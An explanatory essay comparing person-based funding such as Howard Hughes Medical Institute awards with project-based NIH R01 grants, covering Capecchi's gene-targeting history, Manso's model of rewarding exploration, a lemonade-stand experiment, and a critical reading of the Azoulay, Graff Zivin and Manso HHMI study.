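# Funding scientists or funding projects: the evidence on breakthrough research

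## The two kinds of award and how their results are measured

Funders of science mainly use two kinds of award. In project-based funding, a scientist proposes a piece of work, reviewers judge the proposal, and the award pays for that work. In person-based funding, reviewers mainly judge the scientist, who may then change what they work on. Project-based grants are more common. In American biomedicine the standard one is the R01, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research. The best-known person-based award in the field comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit that supports scientists for a renewable term of years while they stay at their own universities. Scientists and economists disagree about which kind of award produces more breakthroughs, and much of the argument concerns one study, *Incentives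 and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), which found that HHMI investigators went on to publish papers in the most cited 1% at nearly twice the rate of similar scientists on NIH grants.

Azoulay and colleagues begin with a 1980 case involving Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah who had been injecting DNA into the nuclei of living cells through glass needles. When he injected many copies of a DNA segment, the cell joined them head to tail in a single chain. As Capecchi recounts in *Gene Targeting*, his laboratory showed that the cells did this by homologous recombination, a process in which two matching stretches of DNA break and rejoin without changing the sequence at the join. He reasoned that if the same machinery would act between an injected molecule and the matching gene on a chromosome, he could alter any gene he chose, which is called gene targeting.

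Mario Capecchi's 1980 application to NIH contained three projects. The reviewers liked the two that extended his earlier work but unanimously opposed the third, gene targeting, because they thought the chance that injected DNA would ever reach its matching sequence in the genome was vanishingly small. NIH funded the grant and strongly advised him to drop that part. He instead put almost all his effort into it and, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Biography 41*, money from the other projects. Capecchi later wrote, in a passage that the reform group Good Science Project reproduces, that without strong data inside the grant's four years his NIH funding "would have come to an abrupt end". He had the data by 1984, and the reviewers of his next application opened their critique with "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice". In 2007 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine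 with Martin Evans and Oliver Smithies for work that lets researchers switch off chosen genes in mice. By then he was an HHMI investigator (HHMI, 2007).

People use this story to argue against project-based funding, and it does show a panel misjudging a proposal. But the panel was right that the event was rare. Capecchi later estimated about one targeted insertion for every thousand random ones, and he had designed his experiments to detect something very infrequent. NIH money also paid for the work, and NIGMS (2007), the NIH institute for general medical sciences, dates its support for him to 1968. He faced no penalty for ignoring the reviewers while the grant ran, but if the work had failed, the next panel would have seen four years of funding and no result. One success also can't show how often such risks succeed, since scientists who defied their reviewers and found nothing have had little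 reason to write about it.

### What an award bundles together

The labels "person-based" and "project-based" describe only what the funder selects. Every award also has a total amount of money, a term (the number of years it runs before review), and a rule for renewal, including what happens to the funding if renewal is refused. It gives the scientist some amount of feedback and some freedom to change course during the term.

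A funder could set each of these six features separately, and some do. The Pew and Searle scholarships go to American life scientists who are just setting up a laboratory. Like HHMI, their juries look for a strong record and exceptional promise without judging the merits of a project. But Azoulay and colleagues describe them as one-time awards of $60,000 a year for four years (Pew) and $80,000 a year for three (Searle), so winners still had to attract NIH grants to keep their research going. NIH also runs its own person-based scheme, the Director's Pioneer Award. Nintil, a blog on how science works as an institution, puts it at about $700,000 a year, close to HHMI's level, but for five years and without HHMI's long run of renewals.

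The R01 and the HHMI award differ on all six features, so a difference in results between their holders could come from any of those features.

### The R01 and the HHMI investigator award

The table lists the main terms. Those for the 1990s and 2000s come from Azoulay and colleagues, and the later ones come from Nintil's review, written in the early 2020s. Either funder may have changed its terms since.

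| Feature | NIH R01 | HHMI investigator award |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder selects | A described project, usually with preliminary results | A scientist, whom a university must nominate |
| Term, 1990s | Typically three to five years | Three, five or seven years, depending on academic rank |
| Term, early 2020s | About five years | Seven years |
| Renewal | Every review is much alike; money stops after a refusal | Lenient first review, stricter second; two more years of money after a refusal |
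| Freedom to change course | Limited between reviews | Wide, and HHMI encourages its use |
| Feedback | Written critique of the application, uneven in depth | Oral defence before eminent scientists, plus annual meetings |
| Money | About $225,000 a year in direct costs (2007) | Roughly $1 million a year (early 2020s) |

The length of the R01 is disputed. Azoulay and colleagues compare a three-year R01 with a five-year HHMI term in their summary of the two awards, but elsewhere in the paper they say R01s typically last three to five years. Nintil objects that fewer than one R01 in ten runs for three years or less, and that this was already true when the study came out. The three-year figure comes from a tabulation that pools grants from as far back as the 1970s. HHMI appointed the scientists in the study between 1993 and 1995, usually for a first term of five years. About 70% were associate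 professors, who got five years, while assistant professors got three and full professors seven. The HHMI term was therefore longer, but only by perhaps two years. The gap was again about two years by the early 2020s, after both terms had grown.

The renewal rules differ far more. HHMI ended the appointments of 15.5% of the investigators in the study after their first term, and 28% of the remainder after their second. Those who lost the award kept receiving money for two years, which gave them time to look for other support without closing their laboratories. According to Nintil, HHMI's renewal rate is over 80%, with a median of 16 years of support, whereas the chance of renewing an R01 starts at around 30%.

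Investigators told Azoulay and colleagues that the first HHMI review was rather lax, and that reviewers cared more about whether an investigator had taken on uncertain new projects than about achievements. The economists checked this against renewal records. At the second review, each additional paper in the most cited 1% was associated with an increase of about five percentage points in the chance of renewal. At the first review, papers of any kind made no detectable difference. The samples are small (71 scientists at the first review, 60 at the second), but the estimates for the first review are very close to zero, so the investigators' impression was probably accurate.

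An HHMI investigator up for renewal submits five papers from the past five years and a short proposal for the next five, then defends the work in person before a panel from outside HHMI. The median investigator published 25 papers in the five years after appointment, so the five-paper limit prevents anyone from winning renewal on volume. The review takes six weeks, compared with at least three months at NIH, where success typically depends on a long list of the team's accomplishments.

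The funding from the two awards overlaps more than the table suggests. According to Nintil, the HHMI award covers the investigator's salary, part of the research budget and some expensive equipment, but not every laboratory cost, and HHMI investigators continue to apply for NIH grants. Feng Zhang, an HHMI investigator since 2018, won R01s in 2019 and 2020. Many of the scientists cited as examples of person-based funding in this debate have held both kinds of award at the same time.

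### Why neither is a pure case

Nintil describes the pure version of each kind of award. A funder of projects alone would pay for well-defined work with a known deliverable, and would stop paying if the work missed its goals. The focused research organization, a newer kind of non-profit team with a fixed life and budget and one defined thing to build, comes close to this. A funder of people alone would meet all of a scientist's needs for life, without further review. The nearest historical match is a scientist rich enough to need no funder, such as Alfred Loomis, who equipped a first-rate laboratory with his Wall Street profits. Real funders avoid this second extreme because they could end up paying for decades without results. They also hesitate to reserve the right to stop funding at any moment, since no one would then begin slow work. Nearly all of them settle on a fixed term with a review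 at the end.

The R01 depends a good deal on judgements of the person. Reviewers know an applicant's reputation as well as their list of accomplishments, and *Alternative Models of Research Funding*, by Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, includes the name and fame of applicants and their institutions among the things that decide who gets a grant. Scientists can also be less bound to the project than it appears. Because NIH panels want preliminary results, scientists often propose work they have already partly done, and they spend some of the money on other things. Capecchi's gamble was an extreme case of this common practice.

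HHMI considers plans as well as people. Its jury first narrows the list of nominees by visible signs of quality, above all a high-impact paper not co-authored by the nominee's former mentor. It then examines the remaining nominees' credentials and future plans in depth. The jury also treats an NIH grant as a sign that a scientist can manage a laboratory, so winning project-based funding helps a scientist win person-based funding. Nintil guesses that NIH's choices are 80% about projects and 20% about people, and HHMI's 70% about people and 30% about projects. Nobody has measured these shares, but the procedures suggest that both funders weigh people and projects rather than choosing on one alone.

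The contrast between the two kinds of award is less clear than the slogan "people, not projects" suggests. Andy Matuschak, in his note *Fund people, not projects*, credits the slogan to the computer scientist Alan Kay. In a 2004 speech accepting an engineering prize, Kay called the principle a main reason for the success of ARPA, the US defence research agency that backed much early computing, and of Xerox PARC, the company laboratory in California where he had worked. He said both places looked for self-motivation and ability and then did without conventional oversight, which he thought was hardly possible with such people anyway. He was recalling a success he had taken part in, and he assumed that the funder could recognise the right people. HHMI uses the same words about its own programme.

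### Measuring a breakthrough

Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) point out in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that a breakthrough can be identified only afterward, by its results. Researchers who compare awards therefore use four countable stand-ins for breakthroughs.

The most common measure is a paper's citation rank. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so researchers rank each paper only against others from its own field and year. Azoulay and colleagues did this for the life sciences with citations counted up to early 2008. A paper from 1980 needed 98 citations to reach the top 5% of its year, and a paper from 2000 needed 57. Researchers usually use papers in the top 1% of their field and year as a stand-in for breakthroughs. Azoulay and colleagues also compared each scientist's papers with that scientist's earlier work. A hit is a paper that ranks above the best one the scientist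 published before the award, and a flop is one that ranks below the worst.

Citation ranks disadvantage ideas that are slow to gain recognition. Franzoni and Veugelers cite work by Wang and colleagues on papers that combine sources in new ways. Such papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited, but also more likely to attract few citations or none, and the successful ones took longer to become highly cited. The HHMI study counted papers published through 2006, and the most recent had only about two years to collect citations, so the count probably missed some of the most original late work. The top 1% threshold is also lower than the word "breakthrough" suggests. The average HHMI investigator in the study had more than eight top 1% papers before the appointment began, and the average scientist in the comparison group had nearly four. These are very good papers, but few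 of them can be as important as gene targeting.

Another approach measures novelty from what a paper is about. The US National Library of Medicine tags biomedical papers with subject keywords from a controlled list, which held 24,767 terms in 2008. Azoulay and colleagues dated each keyword from the first year it appeared on any paper in PubMed, the library's index, and used the average age of a scientist's keywords as a measure of novelty. They also compared each scientist's keywords before and after the award, since a small overlap suggests a change of direction. More recent researchers search titles and abstracts for new words and phrases, and Franzoni and Veugelers report that such measures identify Nobel-winning papers better than citation-based ones do. All of these measures are limited because novel work does not always succeed. Many new ideas are wrong, and other work that Franzoni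 and Veugelers review found that the most cited papers are largely conventional, with a small unusual element. Keyword age is also imprecise, because papers on new subjects carry old, general tags as well. Even the future HHMI investigators had an average keyword age of about 23 years.

Prizes and elections to bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences come closer to what most people mean by a breakthrough, because other scientists have judged the work important. But the Academy's existing members elect new ones, and many of them are HHMI investigators, so Azoulay and colleagues gave little weight to their own figures on elections. The Nobel Prize is too rare to show a difference between two groups of this size. One of the 73 HHMI investigators in the study had won it, as had one of the 393 scientists in the initial comparison group. It can also come late, as it did for Capecchi,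 who won 27 years after the application.

Researchers can also ask experts to rate the work directly, either as a proposal or once it is complete. Experts can recognise a valuable idea before it has gathered citations, and they can tell a useful method from a fashionable topic. But they often disagree. Gigerenzer and colleagues review several studies, all on proposals rather than completed work, in which reviewers of the same application reached quite different verdicts. Discussion increases agreement within a panel but reduces agreement between panels. A panel's rating therefore depends partly on who sat on it, and even a unanimous panel can be wrong, as the one that reviewed Capecchi's application was.

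## Why forgiving early failure should lead scientists to explore

Mario Capecchi kept working on gene targeting even though a failure would probably have ended his NIH funding. A scientist who cared more about keeping a laboratory open would have taken the NIH panel's advice to drop it. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out when the cautious choice is rational and what terms would change it. His paper is mostly about how companies should pay managers, but he and his co-authors on the HHMI study applied the same reasoning to grants.

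### When an untried method is worth a try

In the model, a person works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. The person can use a method with a known chance of success or an untried method whose chance is unknown. Economists call the first choice exploitation and the second exploration. For a research grant, the person is the scientist and each period is part of the award.

The untried method looks worse than the known one at the start. If it succeeds once, the scientist has reason to think it is better than the known method, and if it fails, reason to think it is even worse than it first looked. A sensible explorer therefore tries the new method in the first period, stays with it after a success, and goes back to the known method after a failure. The information from the first trial is useful only if there is a second period in which to act on it.

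A short calculation shows how much worse the new method can look and still be worth trying. Call the known method's chance of success p, the untried method's chance on its first trial q, and its chance on a second trial, after a first success, s. Using the known method twice gives 2p successes on average. Exploring gives q in the first period, and in the second either s (with probability q) or p (with probability 1 − q). Exploring does better when

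q + qs + (1 − q)p > 2p, which rearranges to q > p / (1 + s − p).

Because s is larger than p, the right-hand side is smaller than p. The difference is how much chance of success a scientist should be willing to give up in the first period to learn.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the known method succeeds in 55% of years. A new method will either work every year (a 40% chance) or never work (60%), and trying it for one year shows which. Then p is 0.55, q is 0.40 and s is 1. Over two years, the new method is worth trying if q is above 0.38, so here it is just worth trying. The table gives the average number of successful years.

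| Award | Known method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Two years | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Five years | 2.75 | 3.32 |
| Two years, but any first-year failure ends it | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In a one-year award the scientist has no time to use what the trial reveals, so the known method is clearly better. Over two years, trying the new method first is slightly better. It brings 0.40 successes in the first year and 0.73 in the second, of which 0.40 come from cases where the new method works and 0.33 from cases where the scientist has gone back to the known one. Over five years the advantage is large, because the expected loss in the first year stays the same while the scientist has four years to benefit from the trial.

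If the funder ends a two-year award after any first-year failure, the known method becomes the better choice, because a scientist whose trial of a new method fails has no second year in which to return to the known one. The rule discourages exploration less in longer awards. With the same first-year cut-off in a five-year award, the new method is again the better choice, by 2.00 to 1.76.

These are averages, and most explorers in the example do worse than they would have without exploring. Over five years, the 60% who find that the new method doesn't work average 2.2 successes, compared with 2.75 for scientists who never try it. The other 40% succeed every year.

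Exploring is worth even more when other people can use the discovery, as Manso notes for a team that shares a task. In science, all researchers who read about a new method can use it, so a scientist who counts only their own successes will explore less than would be best for everyone.

### Terms that lead a scientist to explore

The example assumes that the scientist and the funder have the same aim. Manso then separates their aims by adding a funder who sees only whether the work succeeds, not which method the scientist uses. Both methods take effort. The scientist can also shirk, which takes no effort but succeeds less often than either method. Before the work starts, the funder promises a payment for each possible sequence of results, and no payment can be negative. The funder then looks for the cheapest set of payments that makes the scientist prefer a given plan.

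Manso illustrates this with a known method that succeeds 50% of the time and an untried one that succeeds 30% of the time at first and 70% after one success. Someone who shirks succeeds 25% of the time. If each method takes one unit of effort, his formulas give the following payments.

| Results in the two periods | Pay that induces the known method | Pay that induces exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 8.0 | 13.3 |
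| Success, failure | 4.0 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Failure, failure | 0 | 0.7 |

To keep the scientist on the known method, the funder pays 4 for each success. To get the scientist to explore, it pays nothing for an early success, because the known method is more likely to produce one, and saves most of the money for a scientist who succeeds twice. A scientist who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

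The funder even pays a little for an early failure. Explorers fail in the first period 70% of the time and users of the known method 50%, so a failure is some evidence that the scientist tried something new. Shirkers fail 75% of the time, but they rarely earn the large payment for two successes, so the payment for failure doesn't tempt scientists to do nothing. Manso recommends paying for failure itself only when the new method is very unlikely to succeed. When exploration is less risky, scientists who fail early only need to remain eligible for the later reward.

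With the numbers behind this table, exploration is a bad idea. The untried method has a 30% chance of success on the first trial and would need about 42% to be worth trying. A scientist who explores produces 0.86 successes on average, against 1.00 with the known method, and costs the funder 4.7 on average instead of 4.0. The payments can induce exploration, but whether it improves average results depends on how promising the untried methods are. In the model, forgiving awards lead to more attempts at new approaches and more failures.

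### What the funder has to promise

The exploration payments work only if the scientist believes the funder will still be paying in the second period. A series of one-period contracts cannot reproduce these payments and often cannot get the scientist to explore. Under such contracts, if the funder pays for success in the first period, the scientist uses the known method, and if it pays for failure, the scientist does nothing. For routine work with the known method, short contracts do as well as a long one.

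Scientists also have to believe that early failure will be forgiven. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches. The bank gave the team a target failure rate of 30%, but in the first year only 10% of its experiments failed. The team's leader explained that they were still trying to win over the rest of the bank: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

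The Austrian Science Fund tells applicants to its 1000 Ideas programme in advance that it accepts failure, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*. The programme removes names from applications before review, so it selects projects rather than people. A funder can therefore promise to forgive failure while still funding projects.

Azoulay and colleagues take from Manso's model that a funder encourages exploration by committing not to drop people after poor early results, even if it would later prefer to. Manso's result is more conditional. The threat of termination discourages shirking, but it also encourages scientists to stick with known methods. If the funder worries mainly about shirking, it should end awards after an early failure more readily than the scientist's prospects alone would justify. If it worries mainly that scientists will be too cautious,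 it should commit to keeping some it would rather drop. Manso gives academic tenure as an example of such a commitment. A funder that selects highly motivated people can presumably worry less about shirking and so offer more lenient terms.

Selection matters in another way when the funder cannot tell which scientists are able. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac and colleagues, 2016) studies an employer who can see neither a worker's ability nor their effort. The employer typically earns most by getting less able workers to give up on an experiment sooner than would be efficient. A patient award is therefore risky for a funder that has chosen less able scientists.

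The scientist also has to learn the first result in time to act on it. Reviewers can sometimes judge better than the scientist whether the work is succeeding, and if they don't share that judgement, the scientist can't know when to go back to the known method. In the invented example, a scientist who tried the new method and never found out that it had failed would average 0.80 successes over two years, compared with 1.10 for the known method, so exploring would be a mistake.

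A scientist who knows the result must also be free to act on it. In an appendix to the HHMI study, Azoulay and colleagues extend the model and conclude that giving scientists more latitude in what to try encourages exploration. The invented example suggests one reason. If a grant paid only for the method named in the proposal, a scientist whose new method failed would have to continue with it. Proposing the new method would then yield an average of 2.00 successes over five years, compared with 2.75 for the known method, so the scientist would have good reason to propose the known one.

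Payments in Manso's model are wages, whereas a grant mostly pays for staff and equipment and rewards the scientist with the chance to continue. The model treats all successes as the same size, and Manso accepts that the best scheme might immediately reward a big early success if a new method could produce one. Funders can also see more than the model allows. Manso argues that a funder with some view of what the scientist is doing should reward the choice of method as well as the result. HHMI's first review, which considers whether an investigator has taken on uncertain projects, comes close to this.

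### The lemonade stand experiment

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each player ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location and price and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content from more than six million combinations. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The best strategy was at the school, with sweeter, cheaper, pink lemonade. A player who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other choices just to match the old profits, so a first attempt was likely to look like a mistake.

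Ederer and Manso assigned players at random to one of five pay schemes, each with 46 to 78 players. They counted money in francs, at 100 to the dollar.

| Pay scheme | Choices outside the business district, rounds 1–10 | Players at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs a round, whatever the profit | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 82% | Over 80% |
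| The same, but the game ends if the first 10 rounds earn under 800 francs | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with 250 francs for a player whose game ends early | 59% | 65% |

Players who earned nothing in the first half and a share of profits in the second explored the most and were the most likely to find the best location. Their profits averaged 111 francs a round over the whole game, compared with 102 for players on fixed pay and 96 for players who shared profits throughout. Yet they were paid less on average than players in either of the other groups.

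The economist Bengt Holmström argued in 1989 that the results of innovative work are too noisy a basis for pay, which points towards something like a salary. In the experiment, fixed pay got players to explore because it forgave failure, but late rewards got them to put in more effort and care. Players on fixed pay spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 seconds for those with late rewards, and only 55% kept careful notes, compared with 82%.

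The threat of early termination removed most of the benefit. Players could reach the 800-franc threshold by following the old manager's strategy, and Ederer and Manso say their prediction depended on this. The closest equivalent in science is a renewal that a competent researcher can win with safe work. Compensating players who were cut off early appeared to undo part of the damage. But the last column leaves out players whose game had ended early, and when the economists counted everyone's final choice of location, the difference between the two termination groups could have been due to chance.

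Players might also have read the pay scheme as a hint about the best strategy. To check this, the economists showed 70 other people two schemes, one that shared profits throughout and one that shared them only in the second half, and had each person roll a die to decide which applied. Of those who got second-half profit sharing, 69% finished at the school, compared with 39% of those who got profit sharing throughout.

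Exploring was profitable in the lemonade game because its designers had made a new location the best one. In a second experiment, with 30 people in Los Angeles, Ederer and Manso varied how promising the unknown option was. Players prospected for gold over two rounds. One mountain yielded gold half the time. The other yielded it either every time or never, and in most versions the players knew the odds of each. They could also stay at home at no cost. Some games paid them a tenth of the gold from both rounds, and others a tenth of the gold from the second round only.

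When the unknown mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 of the 30 players tried it first under the late reward, but only 9 did so when both rounds counted. The imaginary employer's expected profit was also slightly higher under the late reward, at 91 nuggets of gold instead of 87. When the chance was only 5%, forgiving early failure was much worse for the employer. The late reward led 17 players to stay at home in the first round, and the expected profit was 59 nuggets, compared with 76 when both rounds counted.

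Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the pay schemes caused these differences, which is much harder to establish for real awards. But a session lasted about an hour, and players learned how they had done after every round or game. None of the players had spent a career on one method or had a laboratory to keep open.

### Stopping weak projects early

Another model, from Vilkkumaa and colleagues' *Fostering breakthrough technologies* (2015), leads to advice that sounds like the opposite. In it, a funder evaluates many projects at the start and again partway through, and can drop some to free money for new ones. To maximize total value, the funder should start fewer projects and fund them for a long time, but to get as many exceptional projects as possible, it should start a large number and abandon most of them later. The two aims conflict most when evaluations are very uncertain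 at the start but become accurate soon after projects begin.

Parkkali (2024), in *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies*, extends this model and compares the policy of starting many projects to the "spray and pray" approach of some venture capitalists. He explains that this policy lowers the total value of the portfolio because the funder spends money on evaluating many projects and on work it later abandons. Manso's payments have the same drawback in his illustration, where they increase exploration but lower average output.

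The two models conflict less than they seem to, because ending a project doesn't have to mean ending support for the scientist. Suppose the scientist in the invented example has a second untried idea, as promising as the first. With a secure five-year award, they can drop the first idea after a year, try the second, and return to the known method only if both fail. This raises the average number of successes from 3.32 to 3.55. Person-based funding lets scientists stop their own weak projects early without losing support, whereas project-based funding usually ends with the project.

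José Luis Ricón, who writes Nintil, makes a different objection to the policy of starting many projects. The model assumes a fixed supply of projects, but scientists devise projects according to what they expect a funder to support. If they expect an early review, they won't propose a potential breakthrough that needs years to show promise, so the funder's own rule would remove slow work from the pool it chooses from.

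Ricón has no data on what scientists would have proposed under other rules, so this argument rests on behaviour that nobody has measured. It is most convincing in fields where work takes a long time to show whether it is succeeding. Capecchi's gene targeting was slow work, and a review after a year or two might well have ended it. Where a few months' trial can show whether an idea works, scientists have little to fear from an early check. Vilkkumaa and colleagues find that these are also the conditions in which long-term funding for a chosen few is most likely to miss breakthroughs.

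## The comparison of Howard Hughes investigators with NIH grantees

The lemonade experiment assigned players to the patient terms at random. HHMI picks its investigators because they are exceptional, so a simple comparison with other scientists partly measures how good they already were. Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Graff Zivin acknowledge this problem in their 2012 summary of the study for the NBER Reporter, the magazine of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They knew of no chance event that had given HHMI terms to some scientists but not to others who were equally good. Instead, they and Gustavo Manso looked for similar NIH-funded scientists to estimate how the investigators might have done without the award. The three released a draft in 2009 and published the final article in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011.

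### The two groups

The HHMI group is the 73 scientists the institute appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995. The control group is 393 scientists in the same subfields who relied on NIH for their research money and had won prizes early in their careers, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, so juries had judged all of them promising. The economists followed both groups' papers through 2006, 11 to 13 years after the HHMI appointments.

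Before the award, the average HHMI investigator already had more than twice as many top 1% papers as the average control, so any count that ignores this difference overstates the award's effect. When the draft came out, MIT News reported that the HHMI scientists had produced twice as many papers in the top 5% as the prize-winning controls and three times as many in the top 1%. Those ratios use unadjusted career totals and are well above the economists' own estimates of the award's effect.

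The comparison bears on Manso's model only if HHMI was lenient at first. The best evidence of leniency is that published output affected renewal only at the second review. The renewal rates alone are weaker evidence, because HHMI dropped 11 of 71 investigators at the first review and 17 of the remaining 60 at the second, and in groups this small, chance could just about explain the difference. The award was not secure, though, since only 43 of the 71 still held it after both reviews.

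### How the economists made the groups comparable

For each scientist in either group, the economists first estimated a propensity score, the probability that HHMI would have appointed someone with that record. They then dropped a few investigators whose records no control could match and some controls whose records were unlike those of anyone HHMI would have chosen. This left 69 investigators and 348 controls.

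They then gave more weight to the controls who most resembled appointees. The usual weight for a control whose probability of appointment was p is p / (1 − p). Suppose ten scientists have records that give each an 80% chance of appointment. HHMI appoints eight of them, and the other two become controls. Each of the two gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so together they count as much as the eight appointees they resemble. A control with a 10% chance gets a weight of about 0.11.

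This weighting can balance the two groups only on characteristics the economists could measure. A statistical model can roughly imitate the first stage of HHMI's selection, which relies on visible signs of quality, but a publication record doesn't contain what the jury learns from the remaining nominees' plans. Weighting also makes the estimates less precise, because a fairly small number of strong controls account for much of the comparison.

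The second step was to compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. The economists measured how much each scientist's output changed after the appointment date, then compared the change among investigators with the change among controls. This removes the effect of any lasting advantage, such as a better university or more talent, if that effect stayed constant, but it does not remove the effect of an advantage that was about to grow.

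The estimated effect of the award on top 1% papers depends heavily on how the controls are weighted. A plain before-and-after comparison that counts all controls equally gives an effect of about 44%, while the weighted comparison, which the economists prefer, gives 97%. The numbers in the table are invented to reproduce those two percentages and show how the results can differ so much for the same investigators.

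| Group | Top 1% papers before | Top 1% papers after | After ÷ before | Investigators' apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI investigators | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 | |
| Controls, counted equally | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 44% |
| Controls, weighted towards those like appointees | 2.00 | 1.52 | 0.76 | 97% |

In the invented example, the strong controls decline after their best years. Something similar probably happened in reality, because a run of exceptional papers is partly luck and most scientists follow one with less exceptional work. HHMI appoints people in the middle of such runs, so comparing them with scientists who had not had one would understate the award's effect. This is a good case for the weighted figure. But the figure assumes that, without the award, investigators would have declined as the strong controls did. If HHMI's jury could tell lasting ability from a lucky run, some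 of the 97% is due to the jury's choice of scientists rather than the award.

### The effect on papers and citations

In the economists' statistical model, a coefficient of b means that the award multiplied output by e^b, so the percentage increase is e^b − 1. The table gives the preferred estimates as coefficients and as percentage increases. The last column gives I, the investigators' increase in a given kind of paper divided by their increase in all papers, which shows whether that kind made up a larger share of their work.

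| Kind of paper | Coefficient b | Increase from the award | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 0.33 | 39% | 1.00 |
| Top 5% papers | 0.44 | 55% | 1.12 |
| Top 1% papers | 0.68 | 97% | 1.42 |
| Flops | 0.30 | 35% | 0.97 |

For top 1% papers, for example, I is 1.97 / 1.39, or 1.42. Investigators published more of everything, and a paper of theirs was also about 42% more likely to reach the top 1% than extra volume alone would explain. The gain was concentrated at the very top. Since the top 5% includes the top 1%, papers that ranked between the two thresholds must have increased by less than 55%. (The article's introduction and the NBER Reporter both give 96% where the coefficient gives 97%.)

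The 97% estimate is also imprecise. Its coefficient, 0.678 before rounding, has a standard error of 0.240, so a rough 95% range is 0.678 ± 1.96 × 0.240, or 0.208 to 1.148. This corresponds to the award increasing top 1% papers by between 23% and 215%. Chance alone is unlikely to have produced the whole difference, but the data are consistent with anything from a modest gain to a tripling, including the plain estimate of 44%. The range covers only sampling error, not differences between the groups that the economists couldn't measure. Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true".

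Investigators could also have been cited more because the appointment made them famous. Azoulay later tested this by looking at papers that scientists had published before HHMI appointed them, because the award could not have changed the quality of those papers. Citations to them rose after the appointment, but the increase was small and short-lived.

In the 2009 draft, the economists used a second control group of 92 scientists with MERIT awards, which NIH uses to extend the grants of researchers it rates highly. According to MIT News, HHMI investigators published about as many top 5% papers as these scientists and 50% more top 1% papers. This gap is much smaller than the threefold gap with the prize winners, and both are based on unadjusted counts. It could be smaller because NIH had already selected the MERIT holders or because they had longer support than an ordinary R01 gives.

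### Hits and flops

A later paper counts as a hit if it does better than all of the scientist's earlier papers, and as a flop if it does worse than all of them. If a scientist has 49 earlier papers and their work gets neither better nor worse, each new paper has a 1 in 50 chance of being a hit and the same chance of being a flop. Fifty more papers would bring one of each on average. A scientist who takes bigger risks should have more of both.

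HHMI investigators had more hits than the controls, and 35% more flops. In the NBER Reporter, Azoulay and Graff Zivin take the flops as a sign that the investigators were taking bigger risks and were not "simply stars on the rise" whom HHMI had spotted.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investigators published 39% more papers of all kinds. Flops made up about the same share of their output as they would have without the award (the 0.97 in the table). Still, the fact that the share didn't fall supports the economists. If investigators had simply been improving, their worst papers should have improved along with their best. Instead, their best papers improved while their worst stayed roughly the same, which fits a moderate increase in risk. The comparison is approximate because the two percentages come from separate estimates, each with its own margin of error.

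### Signs that investigators changed direction

Azoulay and colleagues also found that the subject keywords on investigators' papers changed after appointment, which suggests that the investigators were not only doing the same work better. The new keywords were more recent than those of the controls and overlapped less with the ones on the investigators' own earlier papers. MIT News, describing a draft of the paper, reported about 10% more variety in the keywords that scientists introduced into their work. That is a modest shift, and a growing laboratory will probably take on more subjects even if its leader is no bolder.

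Papers by HHMI investigators were also cited in a wider range of journals than the controls' papers and the investigators' own earlier work. This suggests that people outside their specialities found the results useful. The range of journals partly depends on the number of citations, though, since a paper with many citations has more chances to be cited in a journal outside its field.

Many Howard Hughes investigators kept applying for NIH grants, and NIH reviewers scored their applications worse than those of the controls, even though the investigators' papers were doing so well. A likely explanation is that they were proposing the kind of uncertain work that panels mark down, as Mario Capecchi's panel did in 1980. Reviewers may also have felt that a scientist with HHMI money needed a grant less, or investigators may have put less effort into applications their laboratories no longer depended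 on.

The draft also compared the scientists each group had trained. MIT News reports that the average HHMI investigator had mentored 1.13 people who went on to win early-career prizes, compared with 0.24 for the average control. An award that lets a laboratory try new things might well help its students, but a famous laboratory can also choose the applicants it wants, and these averages don't adjust for that.

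### When the gap opened

The two groups did not diverge until four to five years after the appointments. If HHMI had only chosen scientists whose work was already improving quickly, the gap should have appeared at once, as papers already under way came out. The delay would fit investigators starting new work that needed time to succeed, but it would also fit new staff and equipment improving results only after some years. The timing is therefore better evidence against a pure head start than for any one feature of the award.

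A funder that judged such a programme after three years would have found no gap between the groups. The gap appeared around the time most of the investigators faced their first review, when many R01s from the same year would already have ended. Strict reviewers would have had little evidence at that point, because most of the papers that eventually set the investigators apart had not yet been published.

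### What the economists say the study cannot settle

Azoulay and colleagues argue that HHMI's funding terms led scientists to explore. Avice Meehan, then a vice president of the institute, also credited its choice of people, telling MIT News that it had "identified highly creative scientists and given them the freedom" to pursue important research. The study's design can't fully separate the effect of the terms from the effect of selection. Azoulay called the paper "the first word on the topic, not the last" and said he hoped to bring randomised trials to science policy.

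Azoulay also denied that the paper implied NIH should become a version of HHMI. Much of the public value of science comes from refining existing discoveries, and short grants with defined aims suit that work. The study compares how much two groups of scientists explored and how often they succeeded, but it does not show how much exploration a country should fund. Azoulay called the right mix an open question and thought funders with different approaches might usefully divide the work.

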